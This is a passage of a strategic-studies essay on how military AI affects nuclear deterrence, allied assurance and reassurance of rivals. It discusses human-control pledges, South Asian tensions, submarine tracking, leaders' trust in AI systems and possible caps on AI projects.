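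Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. An inspector at a command post might see an officer at a console but could not tell whether the officer was free to refuse, or whether a software update would remove the need for an officer the next day. A government would be unlikely to allow a closer look, because the details would show an enemy how to disable its command system. A state that automates as insurance could hide the system, as Moscow hid Dead Hand during the Cold War, but a state that automates to coerce others has to announce it, because a secret threat cannot influence them. Verification is therefore most needed for states that automate because they fear for their survival.

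A pledge of human control can still serve deterrence, assurance and reassurance to some extent. It weakens deterrence very little for a country with a secure second-strike force, such as the United States. British MPs thought Putin was about equally likely to carry out a nuclear threat whether he kept the decision himself or gave it to a computer. The pledge reassures rivals only that a software fault will not fire American missiles. China would still not know whether a president with AI-assisted targeting might choose to strike first.

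Allies would probably welcome a US commitment to keep the launch decision with a person, though it leaves open de Gaulle's question of whether a president would risk an American city to defend an ally. An American system that retaliated automatically for an attack on Tokyo would remove that doubt for Japan. But a sensor error there could then start a nuclear war, and no Japanese government has asked for such a system. By keeping the decision with a person, Washington accepts some fear of abandonment among allies to avoid a much greater fear of entrapment.

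The pledge to keep a human in control of launch is harder for a state that doubts its forces would survive, because the state would give up a way to protect its ability to retaliate. Such a state might keep its word only if others stopped giving it reasons to automate. CSIS suggests agreeing on norms or treaties about attacks on the parts of a rival's network that process information and make decisions. If Washington promised not to cut Chinese or Russian leaders off from their forces, Beijing and Moscow would have less need for a Dead Hand. But the United States hopes to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war partly by disrupting enemy command systems, and giving that up would be much harder than pledging to keep a human in control.

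## When the three tasks conflict and when they do not

The United States gives up less by pledging to keep humans in control than North Korea would, and most measures likewise have different effects in different rivalries. Six conditions largely determine how sharply deterrence, assurance and reassurance conflict in a particular case.

### Whether the state protects anyone else

A state that protects only itself has no allies to assure, and it can credibly threaten to retaliate for an attack on its own cities even if it cannot limit the damage it would suffer. A state that protects allies may need forces that can fight on the rival's territory, and the rival cannot easily tell those from forces meant for conquest.

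Jervis's example is France after the First World War. France had promised to defend its allies in Eastern Europe, including Poland. It could do so only with an army able to attack Germany from the west, and such an army would have threatened even a peaceful Germany. France put much of its money into fortifications along the German border. When Germany invaded Poland in 1939, French troops advanced a few miles and then withdrew. Jervis concedes that the threat to Germany was largely hypothetical, since France did not intend to keep its promise once Germany was strong.

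The three tasks conflicted only mildly for China during most of its nuclear history. From its first test in 1964 until about 2019, it built no more than a few hundred warheads, promised never to use them first and made no explicit commitment to defend its treaty ally, North Korea, with nuclear weapons. It did not need to be able to disarm the United States, and American planners did not fear that it could.

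The rivalry between India and Pakistan suggests that guarantees to allies are not the main reason states threaten each other's arsenals. It has been tense even though, until recently, neither country had offered to protect another with its nuclear weapons. India has another reason to want damage limitation. It has the stronger conventional forces and wants to be able to punish Pakistan for attacks by militant groups, but Pakistan threatens to use short-range nuclear weapons against invading troops. If India could destroy those weapons, it would be freer to act. In 2019 Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was acquiring more accurate weapons and better surveillance than it needed to retaliate against cities, and that some Indian officials were attracted to pre-emptive strikes.

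In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there in May, and Pakistan struck back. CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute, calls this the most serious crisis since the two countries became nuclear powers in 1998, and the first in which two nuclear-armed states hit each other's territory with missiles. South Asian Voices (2026), an online journal, reports that 125 aircraft took part and that the strikes used AI targeting against major cities and military bases.

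The nuclear forces may also be moving closer to readiness. India long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Akram (2026), a former Pakistani ambassador, reports in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has for the first time listed 12 of India's 190 warheads as deployed. Akram takes this to mean that India has mounted them on delivery systems. CISS warns that such a change would leave leaders less time to decide and encourage Pakistan to raise its alert level in a crisis.

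AI adds to these pressures even if it is never used in nuclear weapons. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, argues that leaders may escalate quickly if they fear an enemy is watching or targeting their command systems. Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, say that India leads in military AI and is forcing Pakistan to follow. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, says that Pakistan is modernizing its forces mainly to make them harder to destroy, and less to enlarge them. Most of these accounts come from Pakistan, and Indian officials would reply that they are also arming against China. Even so, the rivalry shows that deterrence and reassurance can conflict badly when neither side has an ally to protect.

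Pakistan may have taken on a guarantee in September 2025, when it signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities "will be made available" under the pact, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Extends Nuclear Deterrence to Saudi Arabia*. Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan's mutual defence pact sets a precedent* notes that no other nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty has offered a mutual defence clause to a partner without nuclear weapons.

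Others doubt that this amounts to nuclear protection. Akhtar argues that Pakistan's deterrent exists because of the threat in South Asia and cannot be transferred. APLN's *Paper Promises* describes the pact as a political signal that changes little in practice, and CSIS's *All Military Means?* warns that Pakistan could not credibly keep such a commitment. They are probably right for now. But if Pakistan tried to make the promise believable, it might need longer-range missiles or weapons on Saudi soil. Iran and Israel would have to consider whether those weapons were intended for use against them, and India would count the weapons as part of the force it faced.

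### How much of the rival's force would survive

AI that finds hidden weapons is most frightening to a state that has few of them. Suppose better tracking lets a first strike destroy 95 per cent of an arsenal instead of 80 per cent. A rival with 1,500 warheads would be left with 75 instead of 300, which is still enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities. A rival with 50 would be left with two or three instead of ten, and missile defences might stop those.

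Russia was a mild case when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it had thousands of warheads. North Korea does not. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, points out that it has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It stays secure only as long as some of those weapons would survive an attack. South Korea's plans for pre-emptive strikes assure its own citizens but threaten the weapons that the North Korean government depends on for protection. In 2022 North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

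The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that North Korea and Pakistan may find automation more tempting because they feel vulnerable. He adds that dictators who fear disloyal officers may also prefer software because it cannot refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime. Dictators dislike giving up control, but Horowitz thinks their distrust of their own people could outweigh that.

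A count of warheads can overstate the margin, because surviving weapons are useless without an order to fire. This is why Pershing II missiles could worry the Soviet Union even though it had thousands of warheads.

### Whether others can tell defence from offence

In 1978 Jervis asked whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage, and whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. The answers combine to produce four possible "worlds". The AI uses in the last column are not his.

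| World | What Jervis expected | His nuclear example | An AI use that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage, and forces look alike | Arms races, and crises that turn into wars | Both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other | General-purpose satellites and software that find mobile launchers before the rival learns to hide them |
| Defence has the advantage, and forces look alike | Suspicion, though both sides can still be safe | Both sides have missiles that are too costly to destroy | The same satellites, after the rival has covered its roads and added decoys |
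| Attack has the advantage, and forces look different | Possible aggression, but with warning | Both sides rely on submarines that the other can find | Sensors laid in the waters where a rival keeps its missile submarines, if they worked |
| Defence has the advantage, and forces look different | A world that is "doubly stable" | Both sides rely on submarines that nobody can find | Hardening one's own command networks |

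Jervis liked missile submarines because one side's submarine missiles cannot destroy the other side's submarines, so each government can decide how many it needs without worrying about the other's total. He suggested that a state with no wish to strike first could prove it by giving up research on hunting submarines. But he saw that navies have innocent reasons for such research, since they need to learn how an enemy might find their own missile submarines and to protect shipping from attack submarines. AI makes it harder to separate these purposes from preparation for a first strike, because software that recognizes the sound of an attack submarine could learn to recognize a missile submarine too.

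Hardening command networks is a much clearer case. When an AI system finds flaws in a country's own networks and engineers repair them, the rival's missiles are no easier to find than before. A leader who trusts the network also has less reason to fire early. The software could search a rival's networks as well, so it reveals little about its owner's intentions, but the repairs do not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate.

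The purpose of submarine tracking depends partly on where it happens. Sensors near American ports protect American submarines, but the same sensors in the South China Sea, where China bases missile submarines, would threaten China's deterrent. The United States might have to hunt Chinese attack submarines there to defend the Philippines, a treaty ally, so a deployment meant to honor that commitment would look offensive.

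The ABM Treaty eased this problem for early-warning radars by restricting where each side could build them. China had no such rule to reassure it about the THAAD radar in South Korea.

### Whether countermeasures arrive in time

Suppose an attacker needs three years to build a network for tracking submarines, and the defender needs five to build quieter submarines. If both start together, the defender is exposed for two years. If the defender learns of the network only when it begins working, the defender is exposed for five.

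After Sputnik, Americans feared a surprise attack on their bomber bases. Only three years later, in November 1960, the US Navy sent its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles on patrol, and those missiles were safe from such an attack. The Soviet navy was slower and did not build very quiet submarines until the 1980s.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects that no technical advantage will last long, because rivals will copy or offset it. He compares the tracking of mobile targets to an insurance company's phone app that learns a customer's driving habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Missile launcher crews also have habits, which they could easily change, but only if they knew which ones gave them away. Bracken still expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous, partly because he thinks military AI will inevitably affect nuclear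 forces.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. She also hopes that advanced AI could reduce misunderstandings by showing leaders simulations of how an opponent might react to a blockade or sanctions. If rivals used similar simulations, their expectations might converge. Her argument assumes that governments can roughly judge each other's progress, for example from published test results or the scale of computing.

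Brundage thinks speed itself is a danger because developers cut corners to keep up. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. By 2025, companies that had sometimes held back a model for many months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. He argues that Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, while AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

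Brundage has the better argument about nuclear forces. Faster AI research would shorten the period of uncertainty about AI much more than it would shorten the time needed to dig a silo or build a submarine. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast that, by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps is right about openness, though. In the submarine example, early warning cuts the defender's exposure from five years to two.

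Horowitz suggests that the risk may be highest if AI improves at an intermediate pace. If it improves slowly, armed forces will not trust it enough to deploy it, and if it improves very quickly, engineers may fix its flaws before many accidents happen. He worries most about systems that are impressive enough to deploy but still unreliable.

### What leaders believe

Horowitz's framework compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works, and it has three stages. During "automation bias", people trust the technology too much. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot some down. A "trust gap" follows when the technology has improved but people still doubt it. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles even though better repeating rifles were available. Finally, with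 experience, users reach "calibration", when their expectations match what the technology can do.

Horowitz thinks AI most endangers nuclear stability through automation bias, which may lead a government to rely too heavily on early-warning software or to take risks in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance. A trust gap can also cause harm, since officers might ignore a system that correctly identifies a false alarm. But he thinks a little distrust may be useful when the software reports a missile attack.

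The framework describes one group of users at a time, but the protector, its ally and its rival may all be at different stages. Suppose an American system could really find 40 of China's 100 mobile launchers.

- If American officers think it would find 20 and Chinese planners think it would find 80, China will build more weapons or raise its alert level because of a system that no president would rely on.
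- If the Americans think it would find 80 and the Chinese think it would find 20, China will feel safe while an overconfident president may push it too far. A strike would leave 60 launchers able to fire back.
- If both sides correctly think it would find 40, China will still be worried, but its response is more likely to be proportionate.

An ally's beliefs matter too. If Japan thought the system would find 80 launchers, it might feel well protected until its protector proved much more cautious than expected in a crisis.

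Beliefs can also shift without any breakthrough in technology, as Soviet leaders' fear of Reagan's missile defence plan did before the INF Treaty.

Governments may also disagree about what deterrence is. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, explains that the Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" than to frightening someone out of acting. It covers active steps in peace and war, from diplomacy and information campaigns to conventional strikes and nuclear use. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* similarly says that Russia treats deterrence as a continuum. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also aims to keep enemies uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments generally prefer clearer signals.

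People already misread these differences. Zatsepina cites Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who found that Westerners often assume Russia built low-yield nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal, although Russian strategy is not based on that idea. She argues that AI trained on mistaken assumptions could amplify such errors. Software built around American ideas might classify a Russian dispersal of missiles, meant as a warning, as preparation for an attack. Officials under pressure might accept that classification because it seemed more objective than a colleague's opinion.

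Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. A model that had learned Russian doctrine well might even help American analysts correct their misunderstandings of it. Still, she identifies an obstacle to reassurance. A limit that Washington considers generous may mean little to a government that expects its rivals to act early, as it would itself.

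### How many rivals the state must handle

Before 1914 Germany faced France on one side and Russia on the other. It could not hold off both, so it planned to defeat France quickly and then turn east. Jervis observes that even a peaceful Germany would have been almost forced to adopt such a plan, which made reassuring its neighbours very difficult.

Additional nuclear powers did not always prevent agreement during the Cold War. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union long insisted on counting British and French weapons, which could also reach its territory. Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986. The British and French forces were small, and neither threatened to disarm the Soviet Union.

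The United States now faces a harder version of the problem. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institute, notes that for four decades analysts treated nuclear stability as a matter between two sides. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of 300 Chinese silos, it would need 600 more than it needs for Russia, and Russian planners could not assume that those 600 would always be aimed at China. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) calls for both "three-power deterrence" and new capabilities to defend allies. Russia and China would each have reason to plan against all the resulting weapons. AI tracking would have the same effect, because satellites that follow Chinese launchers also pass over Russia.

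Rivals can also be linked in a chain. China adds warheads because of the United States, India improves its missiles partly because of China, and Pakistan responds to India. An American advance in finding launchers could therefore make Pakistan less secure, even if nobody in Washington had Pakistan in mind. Jervis's argument about submarines applies to five countries as well as to two, so the problem shrinks if every country relies on weapons that nobody can find.

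### How each measure affects the three tasks

In the table, "evidence" marks entries supported by a historical case or official statements, and "reasoning" marks entries supported only by argument. All the entries on deterrence rest on reasoning, because successful deterrence is hard to observe. The British surveys about automated nuclear threats gave mixed results, so they do not settle the entry on human-control pledges.

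| Measure | Deterrence | Assurance | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening one's own forces and command networks | Stronger (reasoning) | Little change, or stronger if it covers allies (reasoning) | Unchanged or stronger (evidence: in 1990 Washington and Moscow both endorsed survivable forces) |
| Tracking a rival's nuclear weapons | Disputed (reasoning) | Perhaps a small gain (reasoning) | Weaker (evidence: Soviet reaction to Pershing II, Chinese strategists' writings) |
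| Missile defence | Stronger against a small arsenal, little change against a large one (reasoning) | Mixed (evidence: Japan showed interest in Golden Dome, Britain and France worried about Reagan's plan) | Weaker (evidence: Britain's Chevaline programme, China's reaction to THAAD) |
| Consulting allies | Little change (reasoning) | Stronger, though the effect on the public may fade (evidence: NATO and South Korea) | Little harm (evidence: NATO's planning group did not prevent the Non-Proliferation Treaty) |
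| Pledges of human control | Little change for a state with secure forces, weaker for others (reasoning) | Somewhat stronger, because allies have less fear of entrapment (reasoning) | Somewhat stronger on accidents, little change on deliberate attack (reasoning) |
| Caps on AI projects | Little change if rivals comply, weaker if they cheat (reasoning) | Uncertain (reasoning) | Stronger if each side can check the other (reasoning) |

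Caps have the least evidence behind them, because no government has agreed to one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. In its simplest model, both countries would gain most from cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. The outlook worsens when the model adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, since Jervis thought that many small steps made it easier to cooperate with a rival. That may not hold for an AI lead if one round can settle the contest.

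Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when both countries also face growing risks from AI itself, such as misuse or loss of control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 12 and mutual restraint at 10. It will race even if it trusts its rival to hold back. If racing also brings a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe with a value of −20, the expected value of winning falls to 8, and restraint becomes the better choice. This works only if leaders believe the risk is real.

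Brundage thinks outsiders could verify compliance with a cap on large projects by tracking advanced chips, because a few companies dominate the supply chain, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Enforcing a cap would probably require cooperation from those companies' home governments, which would give them some say in it. But Brundage acknowledges that a country can hide who controls a data centre and what it is used for.

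Horowitz proposes a more modest step, based on the 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters between the US and Soviet navies. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. This would do little to weaken deterrence, and allies that host such systems would benefit too. He expects it to work best in peacetime, and he warns that sharing information could reveal capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems.

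No measure in the table has been shown to help all three tasks. Hardening comes closest, if the protector extends it to its allies. If the United States used AI to find and repair flaws in Japan's military networks as well as its own, China would find it harder to win quickly and Japan would have a practical sign of American commitment. The repairs would not affect China's ability to retaliate. The United States could also consult its allies with little extra effort. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends consulting allies closely about how AI will affect extended deterrence and investing in AI that makes American cyber and space systems more resilient.

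Hardening has a drawback when the rival does it too. Jervis quotes a German foreign minister who said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would change their policies. Even defences that threaten nobody can help a state intimidate its neighbours. If China and Russia make their nuclear forces safer from attack, panic is less likely to turn a crisis with either one nuclear, but American allies have one more reason to ask whether Washington would fight for them.
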